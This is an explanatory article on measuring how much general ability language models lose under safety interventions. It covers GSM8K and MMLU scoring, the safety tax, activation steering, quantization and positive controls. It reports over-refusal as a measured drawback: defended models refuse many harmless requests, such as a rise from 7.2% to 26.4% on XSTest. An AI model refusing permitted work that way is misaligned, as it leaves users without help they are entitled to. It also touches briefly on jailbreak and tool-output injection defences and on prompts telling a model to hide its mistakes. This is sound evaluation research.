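# Capability cost checks in AI safety evaluations: benchmarks, floors and 4-bit checkpoints

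## What a capability cost check is

A capability cost check measures how much general ability a language model loses when researchers change it for some other purpose, usually to make it safer. They run a standard test on the model before and after the change and compare the scores. Papers on safety training and on defences against misuse commonly include this comparison, often in an appendix, with a claim that the model kept its abilities.

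Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *ShallowDefend*. They wanted to protect models against attackers who spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation so that no single message looks dangerous. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to assess the user's intent and commit to complying or refusing before writing each reply. Across five sets of attacks, the share of safe responses rose from 46.1% to 93.4%. The model's score went from 87.95% to 87.41% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and from 74.86% to 74.95% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *ShallowDefend* concludes that the training left the model's underlying capabilities intact.

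The training here is an intervention, meaning any change to a model intended to alter its behaviour. Other interventions edit the weights directly or leave them unchanged. Activation steering, for example, leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, to push its behaviour in one direction. The baseline is the same model's score under the same conditions without the intervention. GSM8K and MMLU serve as capability probes, which are benchmarks, or samples of them, that researchers run alongside the safety test to measure general ability.

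### Why measure ability beside safety

One purpose of a capability cost check is to measure how much capability a defence removes, so that a developer can compare it with alternatives. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports that an add-on monitor lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 0.4 points, while safety training applied to the weights of Qwen3-4B lowered that model's score by about 9 points.

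The check also helps show whether a model gives fewer harmful answers because it has learned to decline harmful requests or because it is broken. A model that can no longer produce coherent answers will also score well on safety, since a judge looking for usable harmful content will find none in gibberish. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), for example, a defence called PriorityGoal reduces a Llama model's GSM8K score from 81% to 8%. A low rate of harmful answers from a model in that state would be weak evidence that it had learned to decline harmful requests. Damage can also go unnoticed when the safety score doesn't change. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) gives this as the reason for measuring accuracy after every intervention, in the same run and on the same saved copy of the model.

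A capability probe does not rule out every rival explanation, because a coherent model can still refuse nearly everything. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that damps some of a model's internal updates when its attention becomes unusually diffuse. With one component removed, the defence still stopped 94% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, but the model refused 83% of harmless requests that touched on sensitive topics. Researchers therefore test for over-refusal separately. In the Qwen3-8B example above, refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, rose from 7.2% to 26.4%, while GSM8K and MMLU scores hardly moved. Ma and colleagues report this as a real drawback. Their claim about intact capabilities concerns what the model can do when it tries, so it may not reassure a user who keeps getting refusals.

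### GSM8K and MMLU as tests

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 human-written word problems. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. A problem in the same style would be: "A gardener buys 4 trays of 18 seedlings. Frost kills 12 seedlings, and she plants the rest in rows of 5. How many rows does she fill?" (There are 72 seedlings, 60 survive, and they fill 12 rows.) Most of the problems are for training, and 1,319 make up the test set. The paper estimates that fewer than 2% of all the problems contain an error serious enough to spoil them.

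The model writes out a solution in words, and a program picks out the final number and compares it with the stored answer. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a flawed solution that happens to reach the right number earns full credit. A correct solution may also earn no credit if its format is unexpected. The rule for finding the number can affect the score more than the choice of model does. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) lists one compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 78.47% under a lenient rule and 20.62% under a strict one. Since the answer could be any number, blind guessing scores about 0%.

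*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions, 14,079 of them in the test set. They cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and many come from practice papers for real examinations. Every question has four options, as in this made-up example: "Which vessel carries oxygen-rich blood from the lungs to the heart? (A) pulmonary artery (B) pulmonary vein (C) aorta (D) vena cava." The correct answer is B, and guessing scores 25%.

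In MMLU's original procedure, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator counts whichever of the four letters the model rates most probable as its choice, so the model writes nothing. Answering takes a single step, whereas a GSM8K solution can run to hundreds of words, and an error anywhere in it can make the final answer wrong. Some researchers instead have the model write its letter and use a program to read it, so the score partly reflects whether the model can still follow the format. *TamperBench* (2026) found that a safety-trained Llama-3-8B scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and traced the low score both to lost ability and to answers that the program could not read.

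Both tests were hard when they appeared. On MMLU, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would score, and the largest scored 43.9%, against an estimated 89.8% for human experts. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model trained in the ordinary way on their problems would need about 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of the test. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, thanks largely to good synthetic training problems. By the end of 2023 the best models had reached 90% on both tests, and their successors score close to the maximum. Safety researchers still use the tests partly because much of their work is on small open-weight models, whose scores can still rise or fall. *ShallowDefend* reports typical baselines for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct of 69.60% on GSM8K and 68.34% on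 MMLU, and considerably higher ones for Qwen3-8B.

A test's floor is its lowest meaningful score, which is about 0% on GSM8K and about 25% on MMLU. Its ceiling is the top of its range, where a model answers almost every question correctly.

### Capability cost and the "safety tax"

Capability cost is the baseline score minus the score after the intervention:

$$\text{capability cost} = s_{\text{baseline}} - s_{\text{after}}$$

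A positive cost means the score fell. For Qwen3-8B above, the cost is 0.54 points on GSM8K and −0.09 on MMLU. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) defines the cost of activation steering as cap(0) − cap(α\*), where cap is accuracy on the probe, α is the steering strength, and α\* is the strength that produces a chosen amount of the desired behaviour. The paper fixes the behavioural effect first because two models may need quite different strengths to reach it, so comparing their costs at equal strength would not be fair.

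The subtraction only makes sense if both scores come from the same procedure. Bhandari and Wade had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reason step by step on samples of 200 GSM8K problems and measured a baseline of 86.3%. The baseline for the same model in *ShallowDefend* is 69.60%. Nobody had intervened on the model in either case. The gap of nearly 17 points is far larger than most of the capability costs that researchers argue about in papers, so borrowing a baseline from another paper is a bad idea.

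Recent work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, calls the same quantity the "safety tax". Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trace the older term "alignment tax" to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. The tax can be heavy: one kind of safety fine-tuning took their 7-billion-parameter model from 81.0% to 26.6% on GSM8K. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it formally as

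$$T = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

where θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before safety training, θ for the parameters afterwards, and J for expected performance on harmless reasoning problems. If performance stays level or rises, the tax is zero.

This definition works because J is an expected value over all the problems one might ask. It becomes unreliable when researchers use two benchmark scores in place of J and read "no drop" as "no tax". A benchmark is a sample of questions, and another sample of the same size would have given a somewhat different score. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is a little over one point. Suppose an intervention does no harm overall but changes which borderline problems the model gets right. The score will then fall about half the time and rise about half the time. The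 rule counts the falls as a tax but ignores the rises, so a series of harmless interventions would show a positive tax on average. Chance variation will also sometimes raise the score enough to mask a small but real loss, which then counts as zero.

*ShallowDefend* reports such a rise. The safety training that lowered Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score by 0.54 points, or about seven problems, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 2.5 points, or 33 problems. Learning to refuse probably didn't improve Llama's arithmetic. The same caution applies to concluding that the training made Qwen worse at arithmetic, or that Qwen's true loss is zero.

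### What can go wrong

A capability cost check can mislead for four main reasons: the probe is insensitive to the damage, the test has too few items and so more sampling noise, the baseline score is near the floor, or the numerical precision changes between runs.

A probe is insensitive when the intervention does not act on it, or acts too weakly to change the score much. Ma and colleagues ran their safety tests in chat format but GSM8K and MMLU as plain text. When they gave their safety instructions to Qwen3-8B without further training, the share of safe responses rose from 46.1% to 71.8%, but the scores on all six capability benchmarks stayed identical to the second decimal because the instructions never entered those prompts. Training did change the model's weights, so the benchmarks could register some effect, but they still did not test the model in the setting where it assesses and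 decides before replying. *CounterSteer* (2026) shows how much the setting can matter. Its defence steers the model only while the model reads material from outside tools, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. On ordinary MMLU questions, accuracy was 81.4% with and without the defence. When the questions arrived as tool output, the defence lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 70.2%.

Small samples are common because generating long solutions is slow. The paper on rotation steering used 100 GSM8K problems, so each problem counts for one percentage point, and the standard error for a model that solves 80% of them is 4 points. Even 500 problems are too few to measure a small loss precisely. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports a fall from 87.4% to 86.6% on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and attributes it to normal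 variance. That is probably right, since the fall amounts to four problems, but a true loss of two or three points would also fit the result.

If a model's baseline score is near the floor, it can't fall much further. The smallest GPT-3 model scored 25.9% on MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%, so an intervention that erased all of the model's knowledge would have lowered its score by less than one point.

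Quantization reduces the precision of a model's weights by rounding each one to one of a few values, so that it takes fewer bits to store. Researchers use it when a model does not fit on their hardware. The weights of Qwen3-14B take up 29.5 GB in the usual 16-bit format (Malandrino, 2026, *Tetra*), while a large consumer graphics card holds 24 GB. But the rounding can itself damage the model. Bhandari and Wade found that a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 36.5% on GSM8K before any steering, against 54.5% at 16 bits. If they had compared a steered 4-bit copy with a 16-bit baseline, they would have wrongly attributed that 18-point drop to steering. A similar error occurs when a study runs its small models at 16 bits and its large ones at 4, then attributes the difference in results to size.

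The word "floor" can be confusing because people use it both for the bottom of a test's scale, which follows from how the test works, and for a minimum score that an intervention must keep, as in "MMLU must not fall below 60%". The second kind is a pass mark, which someone chooses in advance and can also set as a maximum loss. Bhandari and Wade, for instance, accepted a steering strength only if the 16-bit model lost less than 10 points of accuracy. A maximum loss is of little use when a model already scores near the bottom of the scale. With a limit of three points on MMLU, the smallest GPT-3 would pass after any intervention.

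## What safety interventions have been found to cost

Published losses in capability from safety interventions range from nothing measurable to more than 30 points. Most of the studies test safety and capability side by side, but they differ in how strongly they intervene and how they choose which setting to report, and both choices affect the loss.

### Safety fine-tuning of reasoning models

The largest capability losses come from fine-tuning reasoning models for safety. Developers often train such a model in two stages, first on worked solutions that teach it to reason at length and then on safety examples. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how the second stage affects the abilities gained in the first. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-Instruct on long chains of reasoning. That training had made the model much better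 at hard problems but also far more willing to answer harmful questions.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights separately on two datasets, making five passes over 1,000 safety examples from each. They built the first, DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of "thinking" and a flat refusal. The second, SafeChain, comes from an earlier project and includes a long chain of thought before each answer. To measure safety, they gave each model 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. To measure reasoning, they used AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500. All figures in the table are percentages.

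| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 31 points. The resulting model scored lower on all three tests than Qwen-32B-Instruct had before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to about three prompts in ten.

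The averages give the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH-500, yet SafeChain's 10-point loss on AIME24 amounts to only three problems. Pooling all 728 questions gives a loss of 38 questions, or 5.2 points, which is smaller than the 7-point average loss but probably still real.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, measuring accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about 15 points on each. SafeChain lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by one point, or two questions. They suggest the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so the text was close to what the model would have produced anyway. The safety gain was also small, as harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On the other model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8 points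 without reducing harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Xie and colleagues tried to reduce the capability lost to safety fine-tuning by making the safety examples more familiar to the model. Before fine-tuning, they had the model rewrite each example in its own words, but kept the original wherever the rewrite rambled or commented on the task. On s1.1-7B, fine-tuning on the original DirectRefusal examples cut average accuracy across GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions) from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten examples, the average was 48.7%. On s1.1-32B, with AIME24 in place of MMLU-Pro, the average fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original examples and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

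Rewriting the training examples reduced safety only slightly. The 32B model gave harmful answers to 59.5% of the BeaverTails prompts before fine-tuning, 0.5% after training on the original examples and 2.7% after training on the rewritten ones. Since the two fine-tuned versions are almost equally safe by this measure, their capability losses of 21.4 and 8.3 points can be fairly compared. Rewriting looks like a real improvement, though 8.3 points is still a large loss. The safety gap was wider on WildJailbreak, a set of 250 jailbreak attempts, where the share of safe answers was 91.6% with the original examples and 82.0% with the rewritten ones. With STAR-1, a different safety dataset, rewriting recovered only 3.4 points of a 17-point capability loss on the 7B model.

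Another experiment by Xie and colleagues shows why a loss of accuracy is hard to interpret without the safety result. They fine-tuned s1.1-7B with QLoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights in a 4-bit format called NF4 and trains a small set of added weights. With the original DirectRefusal examples, average accuracy was 58.0%, so the training appeared not to have reduced accuracy. But the model's scores on all three jailbreak tests were identical to those of the model before fine-tuning, which suggests that accuracy held up because the training had no effect. With the rewritten examples, the same procedure raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 98.7% and left accuracy at 59.2%, the best result in the paper. It is odd that one dataset had no effect and the other had almost the full effect, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

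Safety training can reduce capabilities much less when it is done at an earlier stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well for about 1% of the training text. When the models had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions that the documents covered, and from 40% to 6% on questions that they did not. Average performance on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 points. The baseline was a separately trained model, so part of that loss could be ordinary variation between training runs. Each model also took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours to train, which puts the method out of reach of most safety researchers.

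### Steering

Steering can do comparable damage. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds internal features of the model that distinguish them, and adjusts those features while the model runs. The paper compared this with asking for the behaviour in the prompt, using 14 behaviours, such as being funny, persuasive or misleading, and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and GPT-4o-mini rated each response for coherence and for how well it showed the behaviour.

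The paper's headline numbers compare Auto Steer with prompting. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 66% of the questions correctly with prompting and 46% with Auto Steer, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 answered 87% and 73%. With no intervention, the models scored 64.1% and 85.5%, so steering lowered accuracy by 17.8 points on the smaller model and 12.1 on the larger one, while prompting did not lower it on either.

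Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour. On the 8B model, the behaviour score (out of 5) was 2.78 with no intervention, 2.98 with prompting and 3.34 with steering. But steering reduced coherence from 4.57 to 2.24. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gave the best overall balance, which is reasonable, though prompting had very little effect on behaviour. On the 70B model, it raised the behaviour score from 3.09 to 3.11.

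The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. The 8B model's accuracy was 61.4% when steered to be persuasive, but 24.7%, about what guessing would give, when steered to be "educational and accessible". Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it had no properly marked answer, so some of the loss probably reflects garbled output rather than lost knowledge.

The researchers ran Auto Steer only at its default strength, and they acknowledge that a lower strength might have preserved more accuracy. They also suggest that the 70B model may have lost less accuracy because the same setting steered it less strongly. They don't give the numerical precision of either model. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether larger models withstand steering better.

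Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, report a much better result, a large safety gain with no measured loss. They recorded models' activations while the models answered normally and while they played other characters, such as a ghost or a bard, from a list of 275 roles. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the model's activations, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis. Models that had drifted away from the assistant end were more likely to give harmful answers. Activation capping limits this drift by changing the activations at several layers:

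$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies towards the assistant end. If that value is below the threshold τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, the minimum is zero and h stays the same.

Capping cut harmful responses from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. Lu and colleagues found no performance loss on four benchmarks: 541 problems from IFEval, which tests instruction following, 1,400 from MMLU-Pro, 1,000 from GSM8K and 171 from EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. The 60% reduction is relative. Such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without capping on the models they studied, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work with it.

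Lu and colleagues chose the setting using the same tests that they then reported. They measured many combinations of layers and thresholds on the jailbreak prompts and the four benchmarks, and picked the one with the best trade-off. This tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is. Suppose that each of twelve settings truly lowers the model's score by one point, and that chance shifts each measured score by about a point in either direction. The best of the twelve would then appear, on average, to raise the score by about 0.6 points. In practice the bias is smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same questions, so chance shifts their scores partly in the same direction. The bias could hide a loss of one point, but not a loss of ten. Choosing the setting on half of the questions and reporting results on the other half would remove the bias.

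Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found that one method could be cheap or expensive depending on what it steered towards. They gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to hide its own mistakes or to be cold towards distressed users. Then they steered it back towards honesty or compassion in three ways:

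- The fixed method adds the same vector to the activation at every token.
- The target method first checks which side of a boundary the activation lies on. If it is on the side associated with bad behaviour, the method moves it to a set point far over on the good side. Otherwise it does nothing.
- The mirror method makes the same check but moves the activation in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so one that is barely on the bad side hardly moves.

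The table gives the results at the settings Herbster and colleagues selected. A language model graded honesty and compassion out of 100. Drops in MMLU accuracy are in percentage points from a baseline of 82.2%.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU cost | Compassion | MMLU cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Fixed | 75 | about 13 | 78 | about 7 |
| Target | 77 | 16.4 | 75 | 3.9 |
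| Mirror | 62 | 3.3 | 71 | 0.1 |

On Llama, the target method lowered capability scores by 16 points when steering towards honesty and by 4 when steering towards compassion. Herbster and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the activations for neutral text, such as MMLU questions, lie around or below the honesty boundary. The method therefore treats much of this text as dishonest and moves its activations a long way, although they need no correction. On Qwen3.6-27B, the same method at the same strength lowered scores by less than a point under honesty steering, which supports their explanation.

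The researchers chose each setting to give the strongest honesty or compassion while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence. They didn't use MMLU to choose, so the measured MMLU losses don't have the selection bias that affects the capping result. One setting that passed the coherence check still lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, so a model can evidently keep writing fluently while getting many more answers wrong. The 70B model took up 141.7 GB of memory, about two bytes per parameter, which implies 16-bit weights.

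### Trade-off curves

The mirror method has the smallest capability losses in the table, but it also restored the least honesty, 62 points against 77 for the target method. If Herbster and colleagues had turned the target method down until it also scored 62, it might have reduced capability no more than the mirror method did, but the results at their selected settings aren't enough to tell.

Researchers can adjust the strength of most interventions, for example by lengthening a steering vector or fine-tuning on more examples. Stronger interventions usually have a larger effect and do more damage to capabilities, but the two often grow at different rates. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal examples, most of the safety gain came from the first few examples and much of the damage to reasoning came later. The model gave safe answers to 89.3% of jailbreak prompts after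 10 examples and 99.5% after 1,000. In a separate experiment, its reasoning accuracy was 56.6% after 100 examples and 16.4% after 600.

The loss of helpfulness from steering can go from tolerable to severe over a small range of strengths. Herbster and colleagues also used the fixed method to make Llama-3.3-70B less abusive, and measured its general helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares each answer with one from the unsteered model. A win rate of 50% means no loss. The win rate was 37% at strength 1, 6% at 3 and 1% at 4. Researchers who each tested a different one of these strengths could reach very different conclusions about the method.

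Researchers can compare methods more fairly by running each one at many strengths instead of relying on a result at a single strength, called an operating point. Plotting capability loss against behavioural effect then gives a trade-off curve for each method. A method is better if its curve shows a smaller loss at every level of effect. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much effect is needed. Bhandari and Wade fix the behavioural effect before measuring the loss, which amounts to comparing two such curves at one level of effect.

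Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, drew these curves for 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, using their evaluation suite, SteerScope. They tested the methods on two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, across 500 concepts. Of SteerScope's 15 metrics, one measures this effect, eleven measure side effects, and three measure how well the method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training data.

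The effect score, Concept Expression, runs from 0 to 2 and comes from GPT-4o-mini, which judged ten answers per concept. The side-effect metrics include fluency, relevance to the user's request, social bias, successful jailbreaks and mistaken refusals. They also include MMLU, with 20 questions for each of the 500 concepts, and easy problems from the MATH benchmark, with 20 for each of 50 concepts. Yang and colleagues combine the eleven into one number:

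$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

Here x<sub>j</sub>(α) is the score on metric j at steering strength α, with its sign reversed for metrics where lower is better, and s<sub>j</sub> is the width of that metric's scale. A value of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of ten percentage points.

Yang and colleagues ran most of the steering methods at 14 strengths. Side effects generally grew as Concept Expression rose. At low strengths, some scores improved slightly. On MMLU, these gains disappeared or became losses when they reversed the direction of steering, so the gains probably came from the particular concepts.

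SteerScope's main finding is that, on both Gemma models, no activation steering method expressed a concept more strongly than a prompting baseline without also causing more side effects. For the baseline, a language model writes a short instruction asking for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. The table shows results for English instructions on the 9B model, with all three scores running from 0 to 2.

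| Method | Gain in Concept Expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Same prompt wording for every concept | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

DiffMean, one of the simplest forms of steering, adds the difference between the model's average activations on examples with and without the concept. It had less than half the effect of the written prompt and made the answers much less relevant. A-PSR, which learns to adjust the steering strength from token to token, had a stronger effect than the written prompt but more side effects. The prompt with fixed wording also made the answers less relevant, because it instructs the model to bring in the concept even if the result makes no sense.

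A prompt has no adjustable strength, so it gives a single point on the plot, and the finding does not show that prompting beats steering at every level of effect. A user who needs a stronger effect than the prompt provides may still prefer steering. The result also depends on how much weight each side effect gets. Yang and colleagues recalculated the combined score with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, on both models, no other method had both a stronger effect and fewer side effects than the written prompt. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few metrics, the share fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a method that beats the prompt.

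It is less clear how far the finding applies to safety. Asking a model to mention a topic is an easy way to get it to do so, but a safety intervention often has to work against the prompt, as with the jailbreaks in *The Assistant Axis* and the malicious system prompts that Herbster and colleagues used. An extra instruction may be easy to override there. SteerScope also covers only small models, with training in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, so it gives no evidence about large models or 4-bit copies.

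### Why the costs differ so widely

Most of these studies found that a large change in behaviour came with some loss of ability. In those that varied the strength of the intervention, the loss was generally larger when the intervention was stronger. The results don't support a general figure for how much ability safety interventions remove.

Safety interventions reduce capability by different amounts partly because some affect text unrelated to safety more than others do. DirectRefusal trains a reasoning model to think briefly and in a fixed form, and the model probably does some of the same in mathematics. The target method lowered Llama's MMLU score because it shifted the activations of neutral text. Activation capping changes only activations that fall below its threshold, which may help explain why it reduces capability so little.

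Researchers also choose their settings differently. Sprejer and colleagues used the vendor's default, Herbster and colleagues chose the strongest effect that kept the text coherent, and Lu and colleagues looked for the best balance between safety and benchmark scores. Lu and colleagues' approach would tend to show a smaller capability loss than the other two, even if all three teams had studied the same method.

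Measured capability losses can differ widely even for the same intervention on the same model. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both fine-tuned s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. Both measured 35.4% on GPQA afterwards, but on MATH-500 Huang and colleagues found a loss of 42.8 points and Xie and colleagues a loss of 18.2. That gap of nearly 25 points is larger than the average capability loss that Sprejer and colleagues measured for steering. The two papers also reported different AIME24 scores before the safety training, 40.0% in one and 26.7% in the other, a difference of four problems. The teams may have run and graded the tests differently, or the two training runs may have turned out differently.

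## Whether a benchmark can register the damage

An unchanged benchmark score is evidence that a model kept its abilities only if the score would have fallen had the model lost some. Whether it would have fallen depends on where the intervention acts, how the evaluator runs the model and how a program extracts the answers. Researchers often assume that GSM8K and MMLU scores would fall because they have in many other experiments, but a test that works well in one study can be useless in another.

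### Assay sensitivity

Drug researchers face the same problem when they try to show that a new drug has no harmful side effect. If patients on the drug have no more liver trouble than patients on a placebo, the drug may be harmless, or the trial may have been too short or the blood tests too crude. ICH E10, a guideline on choosing control groups, addresses this problem under the name "assay sensitivity". The International Conference on Harmonisation approved the guideline in July 2000 for Europe, Japan and the United States (Huitfeldt, 2001). The edition from the US drug regulator, the FDA, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. For side effects, the guideline says that a trial should ordinarily include a group taking a drug known to cause the harm in question. If that group shows the harm and the new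 drug's group doesn't, the trial was capable of detecting it.

In a capability cost check, the baseline corresponds to the placebo, the intervention to the new drug, and a positive control to the third group. The positive control is a deliberately damaging change that researchers make to show that the probe can detect damage. ICH E10 also lets researchers rely on earlier trials if the new trial follows their design closely. By the same reasoning, the large MATH-500 losses that Huang and colleagues measured after fine-tuning are a good reason to trust an unchanged MATH-500 score after similar fine-tuning, but a much weaker reason to trust one after steering.

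The guideline also warns that a company has less incentive to run a careful trial when it wants to show no difference than when it wants to show that its drug works. Most mistakes make a drug look useless, and many of the same mistakes help a company trying to show no difference. Safety researchers who hope to report no capability cost have the same weak incentive, because a faulty test may give them the result they wanted and leave them little reason to look for the fault.

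### Why MMLU missed last-token steering

Bhandari and Wade found a clear case of a test that could not register the damage. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute activations for each token layer by layer. Bhandari and Wade added their steering vector at one layer near the middle of the model, and only to the current last token in the sequence.

In MMLU's original procedure, the model reads the whole prompt in a single pass and generates no text. The steering vector is applied only once, to the last token's activation.

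On GSM8K the model generates its solution one token at a time, and the vector acts on each new token before the model generates the next. A 200-token solution is therefore steered about 200 times. Later tokens also depend on the steered activations of earlier ones, so small errors can build up.

When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token, MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried. As a positive control, they added the vector at every token, including those of the question, and accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the control removed about four-fifths of the model's lead over guessing. The benchmark could evidently register damage, and the score had stayed flat because last-token steering barely affected how the model processed the test. Without the control, the flat score could have been mistaken for evidence that steering preserves capability.

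The flat MMLU score may still have been correct, because last-token steering may leave one-letter answers unharmed. But people mostly use these models to write longer replies, where the steering acts repeatedly, and MMLU does not test those. Bhandari and Wade therefore made GSM8K their main probe. On the 16-bit models, steering towards positive or negative sentiment lowered the GSM8K score by 2 to 5 points.

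They had named MMLU as the main probe in their preregistration, the plan they fixed before collecting data, and they recorded the switch with a date and a reason. Researchers can change tests midway to get the result they prefer, but this switch is more credible because it made "no cost" harder to report.

MMLU can detect damage from some kinds of steering. Scores fell clearly under the fixed method of Herbster and colleagues, which steers every token. A positive control therefore needs to match the study's own set-up as closely as possible. It also needs to cause about as much damage as the researchers want to rule out. A fall of 44 points shows that a probe can detect severe damage, but not that it can detect a loss of 3 points. One way to check is to run the damaging version at several strengths, from barely noticeable to severe, and see where the score starts to change.

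### How scoring rules create and hide losses

Even if an intervention affects the test, the score can be misleading because the program that marks the answers may misread them. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) scored the same Qwen2.5-1.5B outputs on 1,000 GSM8K problems under different rules for finding the final answer. Accuracy was 23.2% under a strict rule and 56.6% under a lenient one. The model often wrote answers in the form "#### $18", and the strict rule didn't accept the dollar sign. That rule rejected 617 of the 1,000 answers, 336 of which another rule marked correct.

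Such a fault sometimes affects the scores before and after the intervention equally and so cancels out. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score rose from 71.0% to 93.0% once the model had room to finish its answers and the scoring program could read those in a LaTeX box. But the gap between the two versions of the test that the paper compares stayed below one point throughout. The same unmodified model had answered both versions, presumably in much the same style.

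An intervention can change the style of a model's answers. If fine-tuning taught Singh's model to leave out the dollar sign, its strict score could rise by 30 points with no improvement in arithmetic. Fine-tuning that added the dollar sign could lower the score just as misleadingly. A strict rule can also hide real damage. If an intervention made a random tenth of the model's correct answers wrong, the lenient score would fall by 5.7 points but the strict score by only 2.3, because the strict rule had already marked most of those answers wrong.

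Singh compared the effects of evaluation settings and 4-bit quantization on a smaller set of 200 problems. Switching to the strict rule changed 45.5% of the answers from right to wrong and none the other way. Replacing the model with a 4-bit copy changed whether the answer was counted as correct on 28.7% of the problems, averaged over ten copies. Turning off the chat template, the markers that present a prompt as a user's message, changed the result on 32% of the problems and lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 47.5%, but on MMLU it raised accuracy from 41.5% to 46.0%.

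Another setting, which the evaluation software had turned on automatically, put each worked example in the prompt into its own conversation turn. A team that runs its baseline and modified models under different defaults could easily mistake this sort of effect for a loss of capability. Singh's experiment covers one small model, so the effects may be smaller in other models.

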